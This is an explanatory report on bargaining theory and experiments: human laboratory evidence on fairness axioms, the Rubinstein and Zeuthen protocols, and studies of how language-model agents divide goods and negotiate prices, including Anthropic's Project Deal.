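Equal division was right most often, but its errors were larger because farmers with good fallbacks often insisted on using them. Deal-me-out allows for this, so it came closest on average. Navarro and Veszteg note that Binmore and colleagues had already found that it predicts well when bargainers take turns making offers.

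Still, 15% of the agreements gave at least one side less than it would have had without a deal. Whether people accepted such agreements depended on the price of equality:

| Loss to the stronger side from equal payoffs, compared with no deal | Agreements with equal payoffs |
|---|---|
| 17% | 32% |
| 44% | about 19% |
| 62% | none |

When equal payoffs would have left one side below its fallback, the odds of an agreement were also 41% lower. In 64% of the pairs that failed to agree, the weaker side refused to earn less than its partner, even when the partner's first offer was better for it than no deal. Navarro and Veszteg suggest that these players wanted to show their power to block an agreement.

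When Navarro and Veszteg used all six solutions together to explain the agreements statistically, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution added useful information to equal division and deal-me-out, while the Nash solution did not. This is modest evidence for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, because it predicted few agreements exactly and on average was no closer to the agreements than the Nash solution.

The chicken farms don't seem to have caused the results. Another 84 people in the two cities divided 150 tokens under equivalent rules, and 87% of their negotiations ended in agreement. Their agreements also violated scale invariance, and deal-me-out was again the closest solution.

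Both versions paid people in money instead of lottery tickets, which brings back the assumption that every extra cent is worth the same. The stakes were also small. Participants in Paris earned about €11 from the whole session, on top of €7 for turning up, so giving up 20 cents for the sake of equality was a small sacrifice. A company might not give up 17% of a large contract as readily.

### How people use a better fallback

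Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) looked more closely at fallbacks in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* They had 176 participants at the University of Aberdeen earn their fallbacks, because people might ignore one assigned at random. Participants earned 15p for each string of letters they converted into numbers in five minutes. One member of each pair got shorter strings, which made it easier to earn a high fallback. The two then bargained over £10.

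Some pairs had two minutes to exchange offers but couldn't send messages. In the other pairs, the two players each made one demand at the same time. They got what they demanded if the demands totalled £10 or less, and otherwise they got their fallbacks.

The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gains solutions all set aside the two fallbacks and split the remaining money equally. If one player's fallback rises by £1 and the other's falls by £1, the first player should therefore end up with £1 more. The table gives Anbarci and Feltovich's estimates of how much more that player actually got among pairs that agreed:

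| | Neither fallback above £5 | One fallback above £5 |
|---|---|---|
| One demand each | 25p | 72p |
| Two minutes of offers | 68p | 87p |

People made the least use of their fallbacks when each had to guess what the other would demand. An even split is a safe guess, and 54% of agreements were even splits when neither fallback was above £5. When a fallback was above £5, an even split gave its owner less than they would get without a deal, and the share of even splits fell to 5%. Among pairs that exchanged offers, it fell from 42% to 8%. Only the 87p estimate was statistically compatible with the full £1.

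Deal-me-out predicts no gain when both fallbacks are below £5 and a gain of the full £1 when one is above it. The players who exchanged offers gained something even from a fallback that deal-me-out would ignore, so their results fell between deal-me-out and an equal split of the surplus.

Earning the fallback may not have mattered much. In a 2013 experiment, Anbarci and Feltovich randomly assigned fallbacks of 5% to 45% of the money. The participants responded about 40% as much as predicted when they made single demands and 60% as much when they exchanged offers. The two experiments differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

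The amount of contact between the players may matter more. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer in which one player had a fallback of about 80% of the money and the other had little or nothing. Many pairs still split the money equally, although this cost the stronger player a lot. But those players met face to face and both had to sign a record of their agreement. In Aberdeen, where the players were anonymous and couldn't talk, very few people gave up money this way.

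### Choosing both the quantity and the price

In most of these experiments, the players divided a fixed amount. In *Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints*, Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello (2023) let a buyer and a seller also decide how much of a good to produce. Each extra unit gave the buyer fewer points than the one before and took more points from the seller. The buyer paid in tokens, each of which moved one point from the buyer to the seller. The players' combined gain was largest, at 103 points, when they traded four units.

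The experiment had 150 participants, who played 30 rounds each with changing partners. They had two minutes per round to exchange offers. Depending on the session, the buyers had 315, 60 or 30 tokens. With 315 tokens, a buyer could easily pay for the best quantity, and the Nash and equal-gains solutions both give each side 51.5 points. The two solutions differ when the buyer has fewer tokens:

| Buyer's tokens | Nash: buyer and seller | Equal gains: buyer and seller | Average agreement: buyer and seller |
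|---|---|---|---|
| 315 | 51.5 and 51.5 | 51.5 and 51.5 | 51.1 and 51.0 |
| 60 | 58.2 and 33.3 | 41.7 and 41.7 | 42.1 and 40.7 |
| 30 | 54.4 and 19.6 | 26.0 and 26.0 | 28.1 and 25.1 |

The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which favours a buyer who is short of tokens. Once the buyer has spent all 60 tokens, the seller can't be paid for extra units. But an extra unit helps the buyer by more than it costs the seller, so when their gains are equal, producing a little more raises the product. A buyer with 60 tokens therefore gains more under the Nash solution than a buyer with 315, even though having more tokens only adds possible agreements. The actual buyers did better with more tokens, as full monotonicity requires.

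The Nash solution fits these results only if buyers are given a weight of 0.5 with 315 tokens, 0.31 with 60 and 0.15 with 30. Duffy and colleagues didn't test the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution separately, because it responds to the token limit in a similar way. With 60 tokens, it would give the buyer about 60 points and the seller about 32, which is even further from the average agreement than the Nash solution.

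The best evidence for the Nash solution came from the first round, when both buyers and sellers opened with offers that gave the buyer a larger share if tokens were scarce. This tendency faded as they gained experience, but people still rarely opened with an equal split in later rounds. Buyers who made the first offer asked for about 9 percentage points more of the total gain than they eventually got. Duffy and colleagues conclude that people may reach equal gains by haggling, without any particular desire for fairness.

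Both sides got nothing if they failed to agree, so equal gains, equal division and deal-me-out all make the same predictions. The experiment is strong evidence against the Nash solution but doesn't show which of those three rules people follow. As in the other computerised experiments, the screen also showed both sides' payoffs from any proposal.

People don't always choose equality when it reduces the total. In a study by Galeotti and colleagues (2018), pairs had to choose between equal earnings and higher total earnings, using an online chat to try to agree on one of two or three fixed divisions. According to Duffy and colleagues, a substantial proportion chose an unequal division with the highest total, even when an equal division was also Pareto-optimal. These choices look more like the utilitarian solution, and they suggest that people favour equality most strongly when the total is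 fixed.

### Which axioms survive

Symmetry has the most support, since most people in identical positions agree to identical payoffs. The agreements people reach are usually Pareto optimal, but some negotiations fail even when both sides could gain. In Navarro and Veszteg's experiment, 14% of pairs reached no deal, although every situation offered gains to both sides. In Aberdeen, 20% of negotiations failed when people exchanged offers, and 38% failed when they made single demands.

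Independence of irrelevant alternatives also held up, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the experimenters mostly removed agreements that would have given one player more than an equal share. People who were going to settle on equal payoffs anyway had little reason to react, whether or not they would accept the axiom in general. The chicken-farm taxes support the weaker form of monotonicity, and the choices of Duffy and colleagues' buyers support the full form.

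Agreements usually satisfy individual rationality, but less reliably than theorists assumed. Navarro and Veszteg quote Kalai and Smorodinsky's claim that two players could not possibly agree to an outcome that leaves one of them worse off than no deal. Yet in two of the 12 situations, more than half of the agreements left a player worse off than no deal.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions also give each side at least half of its best payoff among the agreements that neither side would refuse. Overall, 89% of the agreements in Navarro and Veszteg's study met this condition. But when the farmers had equal fallbacks and one farmer's hens laid twice as many eggs, only 33% did, because equal earnings gave the more productive farmer less than half of that farmer's best payoff.

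Scale invariance fails most clearly. People move towards equal money when they can see both sides' money, and towards equal chips when they can see only chips. *On scale invariance*, by Navarro and Veszteg, reports a later experiment that varied both the payoffs and what each side knew about the other. The axiom held when the relevant information was private and when the rescaling affected only the minimum and maximum of the utility scale. It failed when the rescaling changed the units. The published version, *On welfarism and scale invariance*, adds that the test assumes selfish bargainers, so someone who believes people care about each other's payoffs could still dispute the result.

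## Whether human bargaining norms should guide AI agents

One could argue that AI agents should reject scale invariance because people in laboratory experiments do. The argument has three steps. First, people think a deal is fair when both sides get about the same amount of money. Second, an agent acts for a person, so it should share that person's idea of fairness. Third, the points that its developer assigns take the place of money, so the agent should try to equalise points.

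### From people's behaviour to an agent's rule

The first step is to infer a belief about fairness from the agreements people make, but equal agreements can have other causes. An even split is a safe guess when neither side knows what the other will accept, and Duffy and colleagues thought their buyers and sellers might have reached equal gains just by haggling. Refusals are harder to explain in these ways. *Information Bargaining* (2025) cites research by Güth and others which found that people accept equal offers more often and more quickly than slightly unequal ones. They did so even when the two sides dealt with each other only once, so a refusal couldn't win better terms later. At least some people seem to care about the inequality itself.

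If agent A's principal learns that it would earn $50 from a deal while agent B's principal would earn $150, A's principal may refuse to sign or stop using the agent. The evidence for this is indirect, because participants in the experiments bargained for themselves over small sums, whereas a purchasing manager may care only about the company's profit. A developer could ask principals how much money they would give up for equal terms.

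How people usually bargain doesn't determine how their agents should. In Navarro and Veszteg's experiment, 15% of agreements left someone worse off than they would have been with no deal. People may make that sacrifice with their own money, but an agent that made it without permission would be failing its principal.

The third step is the weakest. Players moved towards equal money when both could see what a chip was worth to each of them, and a cent buys the same things for everyone. If one developer assigns 1 point per chip and another assigns 3, nobody knows what a point is worth. The closest laboratory match is Roth and Malouf's games with hidden chip values, where most pairs split the chips equally. Agents that copied these players would divide the 100 chips evenly, as the Nash solution does. That even split isn't evidence for scale invariance, which failed in those games too. People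 seem to equalise whatever quantity both sides can see and understand, and developers' points rarely meet that description.

Agents will also have to bargain with people, who may reject a Nash split if they can see that it gives the other side three times as much money. An agent therefore has good reason to predict what people will accept, but it can do so without adopting their standard of fairness. Offers that look fair can also be rejected. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, 216 people traded coloured chips whose values were mostly private. Their offers fitted fairness norms better than GPT-4o's did, but were rejected more often. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and language models achieved up to 62%. People and models played in separate groups, so the experiment doesn't show how people would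 respond to the models' offers.

A familiar standard might also help developers who never speak to each other choose the same rule. Navarro and Veszteg got very similar results in Paris and Tokyo. They also quote the economist William Thomson, who wrote that ordinary people readily understand and endorse the monotonicity axioms behind the Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-division solutions. Two developers are probably more likely to arrive separately at "equal shares" than at "the largest product of gains".

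However, the developers also have to choose the same unit. If A's developer equalises points and B's equalises chips, A asks for 75 chips and B asks for 50, so together they again demand 125 chips. Scale-invariant rules avoid this problem. As Navarro and Veszteg point out, economists who use such a rule can describe a wage negotiation in terms of wages, working hours or utility and get the same agreement.

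Human behaviour gives agents some reason to compare payoffs that both sides can check in a common unit, such as money, but no reason to equalise utility points that two developers assigned separately.

### Lessons for platforms and developers

The best-supported lesson is that people tend to equalise the unit that both sides can see, whether that is money or chips. A platform that shows both sides points may therefore encourage them to equalise points, even if the points mean nothing. Showing chips or verified earnings would be safer. This applies mainly to people who approve or negotiate agreements, since a program that only maximises its own utility has no reason to react to the display.

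There is also strong evidence that disclosing payoffs changes the division. Roth and Malouf estimate that when both sides knew what the chips were worth, the average agreement was about halfway between equal chips and equal money. In the ordinary game with chips worth 1 cent to player 1 and 3 cents to player 2, an even split of the chips would have earned player 1 50 cents and player 2 $1.50. With the values disclosed, player 2 got about 32 chips, worth 97 cents, while player 1's earnings rose only to about 68 cents. Developers whose principals earn more from each chip therefore have a motive to keep the chip's value private or understate it. The experiments displayed true values, but a platform can't assume that developers will supply true ones, so it should check the values before showing them. It should also decide what to disclose before it knows whom disclosure would help.

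There is less evidence that negotiations fail more often when equality conflicts with fallbacks. Most of it comes from Navarro and Veszteg, who found 41% lower odds of agreement in such cases. A pair that would otherwise agree 90% of the time would then agree about 84% of the time. Roth and Malouf's chip games can't confirm this, because both players got nothing if they failed to agree. In those games, players who could appeal to either equal chips or equal money didn't fail significantly more often than the others, though failures were so rare that a modest effect would have been hard to detect. A mediator could try to prevent such failures by verifying the fallbacks early and suggesting the deal-me-out solution, but none of these experiments tested that.

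In several experiments, people gained less from a better fallback than theory predicts. Anbarci and Feltovich's players gained about a quarter of the predicted amount when they made single demands, and nearly all of it when they exchanged offers and one fallback exceeded half the money. A mediator that computes the Nash or equal-gains solution gives fallbacks their full theoretical weight. Developers who use such a mediator therefore have more reason to obtain good fallbacks, or invent them, than people who bargain with each other.

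### How language models divide goods and money

Hosseini and Khanna's results give little support to the hope that language models have learned human norms from human writing. If models had learned them, developers might not need to specify a standard. Their four models, all from 2024, answered each problem 100 times.

In one problem, three people share three goods and 5 units of money. The obvious way to give each person one good produces payoffs of 45, 40 and 45, so giving the money to the second person leaves everyone with 45. People proposed this division 55% of the time, GPT-4o 8% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never did. In another problem, with no money, 33% of people chose the only equal division. GPT-4o chose it once and the other models never did. Making the alternatives much more unequal didn't change this.

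Part of the problem seems to be how the models search for a division. Their explanations described handing out goods one at a time to whoever valued them highly, which rarely produces equal payoffs. GPT-4o found an equal division only about 17% of the time even when it was prompted to care about inequality. But poor search can't explain everything, because Gemini and Llama almost never picked the equal division even when they could choose it from a list.

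*Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) tested three models of the same generation on thousands of randomly generated problems. When asked to divide the goods fairly, the models achieved 92% to 94% of the highest possible total utility, compared with 86% for the maximum Nash welfare rule. They did much worse on envy-freeness up to one good, with average scores of 17% to 36%, while the Nash rule always met the condition. A score of 35% means that some agent values its own share at only 35% of another agent's, even with the best good removed from that other share.

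This matters for agents whose developers set their utilities, because the people in these problems didn't all have the same number of points. In the standard version, with five people and 15 goods, one person's values might add up to 450 and another's to 1,050. Maximising the total favours whoever has more points, so a developer could probably get more from such a model by writing larger numbers. The models came closer to envy-freeness up to one good on real problems from Spliddit, a fair-division website where everyone distributes 1,000 points. That fits this explanation, though the two sets of problems differ in other ways.

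GPT-4o and Gemini also did better when the prompt stated the condition as a purely mathematical goal, without mentioning fairness, but Claude still tended to favour the total. Cookson and colleagues suggest that the word "fair" leads models to mix the requested rule with other ideas of fairness. A developer who wants a particular rule should therefore state it explicitly.

Newer and larger models don't necessarily answer more like people. Han and colleagues matched each model's answers with those of 150 people who had faced the same questions. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as its human counterpart 61% of the time, while Phi-4, a much smaller model, did so 67% of the time. The models accepted over 80% of swaps that would benefit both sides, while people accepted fewer than half. But most of the models never made a swap that helped someone else and left them worse off, while a substantial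 share of people did.

Han and colleagues also trained two models on the human answers. Phi-4 improved on some questions, mostly by repeating the most common answer, and Gemma 3's accuracy fell by over 40% on questions about swaps. Han and colleagues attribute these results to the small amount of data. People also disagreed about many of the shares, so there was often no single human norm for a model to learn. If many agents do learn the same strict rule, they may all refuse the same deals.

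Models can also enforce equality more harshly than people do. In *Outraged AI* (2025), four models and a group of people could pay to punish unfair divisions of 30 units. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models punished much more once the split moved from 15/15 to 16/14, but only slightly more as it became more unequal. The cost of punishing also affected their decisions less than it affected people's.

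A model's apparent standard of fairness thus depends on its role. Models that divided goods for others tended to maximise the total, those that judged their own shares opposed divisions that created envy, and those that could punish favoured almost exactly equal shares. When models negotiate, their agreements may not reflect any standard of fairness. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that people settled at the midpoint of the bargaining range, but two small GPT models drifted to the seller's minimum price whether they were buying or selling. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that opening offers influenced agreements between models more than the agents' utilities did. A developer who wants an agent to follow human norms can't rely on the model to do so by default.

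### Training a model towards the Nash solution

Some researchers want models to be less like human negotiators. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, argue that people cling to opening offers, fear losses and settle too early. A model that learns from their agreements therefore learns to miss opportunities that would benefit both sides. Singh and colleagues built a model that learns from such agreements but corrects its proposals towards the Nash solution. It is a diffusion model, which starts with random numbers and removes the noise in steps, as many image generators do. It produces a pair of payoffs, one for each side:

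1. A neural network reads three numbers for each side: its disagreement payoff, its budget and a weight for its priorities.
2. The model starts with a random pair of payoffs and gradually moves it towards pairs that resemble the agreements in its training data.
3. In roughly the last third of the process, the program also pushes the payoffs in the direction that most improves a score. The score rises with the product of the two sides' gains. It falls if either side gets less than its disagreement payoff, or if the payoffs go beyond an assumed limit on what is possible.

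Singh and colleagues trained and tested the model on 25,000 artificial bargaining problems and two collections of negotiations, keeping about a tenth of each for testing. In CaSiNo, people divided food, water and firewood for a camping trip. In Deal or No Deal, the two sides divided books, hats and balls without knowing each other's values. Singh and colleagues rescaled all payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and left out failed negotiations. The table shows the average product of gains as a percentage of the Nash solution's:

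| Data | Correction switched off | Correction switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial problems | 24.3% | 99.5% |
| CaSiNo | 5.6% | 54.2% |
| Deal or No Deal | 67.5% | 88.7% |

With the correction, neither side ever got less than its disagreement payoff. Applying it from the start lowered the result on the artificial problems to 59.3%, and adjusting only the finished proposal gave just 5.9% on CaSiNo.

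The improvement on the two collections of negotiations is hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues chose the strength and timing of the correction by looking at results on the test data, which tends to make a method look better than it is. The corrected model's figures also imply that the best possible product was 0.5 in both collections. That would be the case if the possible payoffs filled a quarter circle of radius 1 and both sides got 0 without a deal, so that the best agreement gave each side about 0.71. But the payoffs from dividing a few books, hats and balls needn't have that shape, so the model may propose payoffs that no division of the goods can deliver.

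Another reason for doubt is that three simpler models trained on the CaSiNo agreements achieved 0.03% or less of the Nash product. If both sides gained equally, each would have received only about 1% of the largest payoff on the scale. It seems unlikely that people who agreed on how to share their supplies gained so little, so the rescaling method or the assumed limit may explain some of the shortfall. People's agreements in the laboratory are usually Pareto-optimal, though dividing one good is easier than dividing several.

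The results also don't show whether the Nash solution is a better target than its rivals. A quarter circle is symmetric, so if both disagreement payoffs are 0, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky, equal-gains and utilitarian solutions all select the same agreement. The artificial problems can distinguish the rules because the disagreement payoffs vary. On the same quarter circle, with disagreement payoffs of 0.1 and 0.4, the Nash solution gives gains of 0.51 and 0.39, and the equal-gains solution gives 0.44 each. But the product of the equal gains is 97% of the maximum, so a model that followed the equal-gains rule would also do very well on this measure.

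Part of the correction is clearly an improvement. If two people take 40 chips each and leave 20 idle, moving to 50 each benefits both. It is also sensible to guarantee each side its disagreement payoff unless its principal has agreed to accept less.

Choosing between Pareto-optimal agreements is different. Suppose A and B both know that a chip earns A's principal $1 and B's principal $3, and they agree on 75 chips for A and 25 for B so that each principal earns $75. A model that aims for the Nash solution would propose 50 chips each, moving 25 chips from A to B. Since A and B chose their standard knowing what the chips were worth, the model would be replacing it with the standard of the model's developer.

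The same method could serve other standards. If the developer replaced the product in the score with the smaller of the two gains, the score would favor equal gains. This would require payoffs on a common scale, which rescaling each side's points from 0 to 1 doesn't provide. A more cautious version would start from an agreement the two sides had already reached and propose only changes that benefit both.

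## Computing the agreement or letting agents negotiate it

Whichever rule two developers prefer, a mediator can compute an agreement from both sides' reports, or the agents can exchange offers until one of them accepts. If the agents exchange offers, neither side has to reveal its utilities to a third party. But this method also rewards the agent that bargains better, which is a poor reason to give either side more chips.

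### Alternating offers

The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of haggling in 1982. Two agents take turns proposing a division. The other agent either accepts, which ends the negotiation, or refuses and makes its own proposal in the next round. An agreement is worth less the later it comes, because each agent multiplies its value by a discount factor for every round that passes. With a discount factor of 0.9, 50 chips in the next round are worth 45 chips now.

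Suppose both agents have a discount factor of 0.9 and A proposes first in the 100-chip problem. Let x be the number of chips an agent can keep when it proposes. If B refuses A's proposal, B becomes the proposer and keeps x chips one round later, which are worth 0.9x now. A therefore has to offer B 0.9x chips and has no reason to offer more. So 100 − x = 0.9x, and x is 52.6. A proposes to keep 52.6 chips, and B accepts the other 47.4 at once.

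This calculation assumes that x is a single number. To see why it must be, suppose the amount a proposer keeps could range from m to M. A responder that refuses can expect at most 0.9M, so a proposer can always keep at least 100 − 0.9M. A responder never accepts less than 0.9m, so a proposer can never keep more than 100 − 0.9m. The gap between M and m is therefore at most 0.9 times itself, which is possible only if M and m are equal.

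The agents needn't be equally patient. Suppose A's discount factor is 0.9 and B's is 0.8. Let x be what A keeps when it proposes and y what B keeps when it proposes. A has to leave B 0.8y chips, and B has to leave A 0.9x. Solving 100 − x = 0.8y and 100 − y = 0.9x gives x = 71.4, so A profits from B's hurry. Here are the results for several combinations:

| A's discount factor | B's discount factor | A's chips if A proposes first | A's chips if B proposes first |
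|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 52.6 | 47.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50.3 | 49.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 71.4 | 64.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

As both agents become more patient, the advantage of going first disappears and the split approaches 50/50. But small differences in patience can change the split substantially. In the last row, each round of delay reduces the value of the chips by 10% for A and only 1% for B, and B gets more than 90 chips. A software agent's discount factor is a number its developer sets, so B's developer could gain about 40 chips by changing it from 0.9 to 0.99, provided A's agent believes the new value.

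Multiplying B's points by 3 or 3,000 doesn't change the agreement in this model, because B only compares its payoff now with its payoff a round later. The model is also closely related to the Nash solution, which is the agreement with the largest product of the two payoffs. A's proposal gives B 0.9 times what B would get from its own proposal, and B's proposal gives A 0.9 times what A would get from its own. The product is therefore the same for both proposals, and the Nash solution lies between them.

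Suppose B's utility is the square root of its number of chips, for which the Nash solution gives A 66.7 chips. With discount factors of 0.9, A would propose 70.1 chips for itself and B would propose 63.1 for A. With discount factors of 0.99, the two proposals are 67.0 and 66.3. If one agent is more patient and they exchange offers very quickly, the outcome approaches a weighted Nash solution instead. With daily discount factors of 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B and an offer every second, A gets about 68 of the 100 chips in the original problem, as it would in a Nash solution that gave it a weight of 0.68.

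### Concessions and Zeuthen's rule

Two computer scientists, Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin, described a different protocol for software agents in their 1994 book *Rules of Encounter*. They called it the monotonic concession protocol, because an agent may never take back a concession:

1. Both agents announce a proposal at the same time.
2. If one agent's proposal gives the other at least as much as the other asked for, they have an agreement.
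3. Otherwise, each agent either repeats its proposal or makes one that gives the other side more.
4. If neither concedes, the talks fail and both get their disagreement payoffs.

To decide who should concede, Rosenschein and Zlotkin used a rule from the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen. Suppose A demands 80 chips, leaving B 20, and B demands 60, leaving A 40. Giving in would cut A's share from 80 chips to 40, a loss of half, and B's from 60 to 20, a loss of two-thirds.

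These fractions are also the highest risk of failure that each agent should accept to hold out for its own demand. A coin toss between 80 chips and nothing is worth 40 chips to A, so A should hold out only if the risk of failure is below 50%. B should hold out at any risk below about 67%. A has less to lose by conceding, so it moves first. It concedes just enough to make B the agent with less to lose:

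| A demands | B demands | A's loss if it gives in | B's loss if it gives in | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 50.0% | 66.7% | A drops to 59 |
| 59 | 60 | 32.2% | 31.7% | B drops to 58 |
| 59 | 58 | 28.8% | 29.3% | A drops to 57 |
| 57 | 58 | 26.3% | 25.9% | B drops to 56 |

The agents keep making small concessions until both demand 50 chips. A concedes first because it would keep 40/80 of its demand by giving in, while B would keep only 20/60. Cross-multiplying gives 40 × 60 > 80 × 20, so the product of the two shares is larger under B's proposal (2,400) than under A's (1,600). The agent whose proposal has the smaller product therefore always concedes, and the products rise until they reach their maximum at the Nash solution.

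Both protocols require the agents to know a lot about each other. Under Zeuthen's rule, A has to know what B would lose by giving in, and in Rubinstein's model each agent has to know the other's discount factor. An agent that can misstate these numbers gains by doing so, much as it would with a mediator.

Agents also cannot reach every bargaining solution this way. In both protocols, each agent compares its payoffs only with its own other payoffs, which leads to the Nash solution or a weighted version of it. Neither protocol gives the agents a reason to choose 75 chips for A and 25 for B, the split that equalizes their gains because B's chips are worth three points each. Developers who want equal gains need a mediator with an exchange rate between the agents' utilities, or agents that have both accepted a rate before they start.

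### How much of the possible gain language models achieve

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tests nine language models against the predictions of an alternating-offers model. A seller makes a product for 30 per unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two agents have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and both get nothing if they fail. The prompts give the agents the payoff formulas and both discount factors but no advice on what to offer.

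The models came from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and the strongest were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, which are no longer the newest. In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself:

| | Agreements | Average rounds | Share of possible gain, ignoring delay | Share of possible gain, counting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
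| Middle models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Weakest models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| Theoretical prediction | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% |

If we ignore delay, the strongest models did almost as well as perfectly rational agents. They took longer than the weaker ones because they explored more proposals before settling. The results in the last column are much worse, but the experiment used discount factors as low as 0.4 per round. Liang and Xu note that a round between two programs takes seconds, and they treat the column as a stress test. For most principals, the undiscounted share is probably the better guide.

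The more practical problem is that weak models sometimes accept contracts that lose money, even when instructed to reject them. At least one side accepted a loss in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, 0.6% of those between the middle models, and none of those between the strongest.

Sarker and colleagues found the same weakness in their five-party games, where an agreement needed four of the five votes. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4 Mini reached agreement in 99.5% of games, but its rate of invalid agreements, in which a party accepted less than its disagreement payoff, was 67.8%. With reasoning, it reached agreement in 95.5% of games and its invalid rate fell to 14.7%. Reasoning lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's agreement rate from 66.5% to 41.5% and its invalid rate from 45.9% to zero. A high agreement rate can therefore include many deals that leave a party worse off than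 no agreement would.

A platform can catch these mistakes with simple arithmetic if it knows the disagreement payoffs. It can also restrict which messages the agents send. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, point out that Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for messages between agents, doesn't ensure that an agreement is efficient or leaves both sides better off. They added software that checks each message against the rules of a negotiation before delivering it.

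The two models reached agreement in about 97% and 93% of trials with free conversation, and both reached 100% with structured alternating offers. With only 30 trials per condition, the difference is one or two negotiations per model. The checks also made the outcomes less variable. But when Albayaydh and Zhao asked three agents to divide resources fairly, only 4.2% of trials succeeded, so the approach isn't ready for larger groups.

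### Which side gets the larger share

Buyer and seller in Liang and Xu's game can pay each other, so the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gains solutions all give each side half of the gain. Buyers got 53.5% on average, but their share differed greatly between companies' models. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

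When the strongest models from different companies bargained with each other, swapping the buyer and seller roles moved between 7 and 18 percentage points of the gain from one side to the other. Google's model got 67% of the gain as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Alibaba's model, though highly capable, got only 27% as a seller. These results suggest that each company's models are better at one role than the other, or more willing to concede in one of them.

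Within a model family, more capable models did better, but only slightly in the one pairing that allows a direct comparison. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gain and a GPT-5 Mini buyer got 35.2%.

Project Deal had similar results with people's real belongings. In December 2025, Anthropic gave each of 69 employees a $100 budget, and their agents advertised goods, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The employees then carried out the deals from one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

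Across all four markets, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did and bought it for $2.45 less. Those are large differences when the median price was $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each.

The employees didn't seem to notice. They rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides and 1 and 7 mean very unfair to one of them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a difference that could easily be chance. If people can't tell when their agent has bargained badly, complaints won't reliably reveal unfair agreements.

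A higher price can be fairer, though. Suppose the seller would have sold the bike for as little as $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $100. Then a price of $65 splits the $70 gain equally, while $38 gives the seller only $8 of it. A better agent can make a deal more or less fair, depending on whom it represents and how good the other agent is.

Some tests of negotiating skill count a larger share as a better result. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, had each of 13 models negotiate a price 1,800 times against a program with a hidden price limit, level of urgency and bargaining style. In a third of the negotiations, no price was acceptable to both sides, and the models almost never agreed to one. When a deal was possible, most of them closed it more than 95% of the time, but their shares of the gain differed widely:

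| Agent | Average share of the gain when a deal was possible |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% |
| A program that concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% |

Claude Opus 4.6 earned about 76% of what the best possible strategy against this program would have earned. An agent that always split the gain equally would score 50%, below every model on the list except GPT-4o-mini. A developer that picks the top-scoring model is therefore choosing one that takes more than half, at least against an opponent of this kind. That may be what the agent's principal wants, but if both sides choose agents this way, the scores don't measure how those agents would do against each other.

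### When instructions matter

Several employees in Project Deal told their agents to bargain hard, but their goods were no more likely to sell and they paid no less for what they bought. The goods they did sell went for about $6 more, almost entirely because these employees had set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic controlled for asking prices, the remaining effect was not statistically significant.

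Anthropic tested this more thoroughly in a follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), in which employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and agents traded the books for them. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model affected the outcome more than the instructions did.

Other evidence points the other way. Liang and Xu describe a competition held by Vaccaro and colleagues (2026), in which 286 people wrote prompts for agents that took part in 182,812 negotiations. How they wrote the prompts was a central influence on the results. In Liang and Xu's own experiment, the discount factors in the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in how the agents divided the gain. The other 10% came from the model's capability, the buyer's level of demand and which side made the first offer.

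The kind of instruction probably explains much of this disagreement. Telling an agent to be tough doesn't change its payoffs, whereas a discount factor changes what it should accept. Liang and Xu also tested very large differences in patience. If both sides knew the level of demand, Rubinstein's formula would give a buyer who goes first 94% of the gain when its discount factor is 0.9 and the seller's is 0.4. With the discount factors reversed, the buyer would get 16%. In Project Deal, higher asking prices also raised the final price, while aggressive language didn't.

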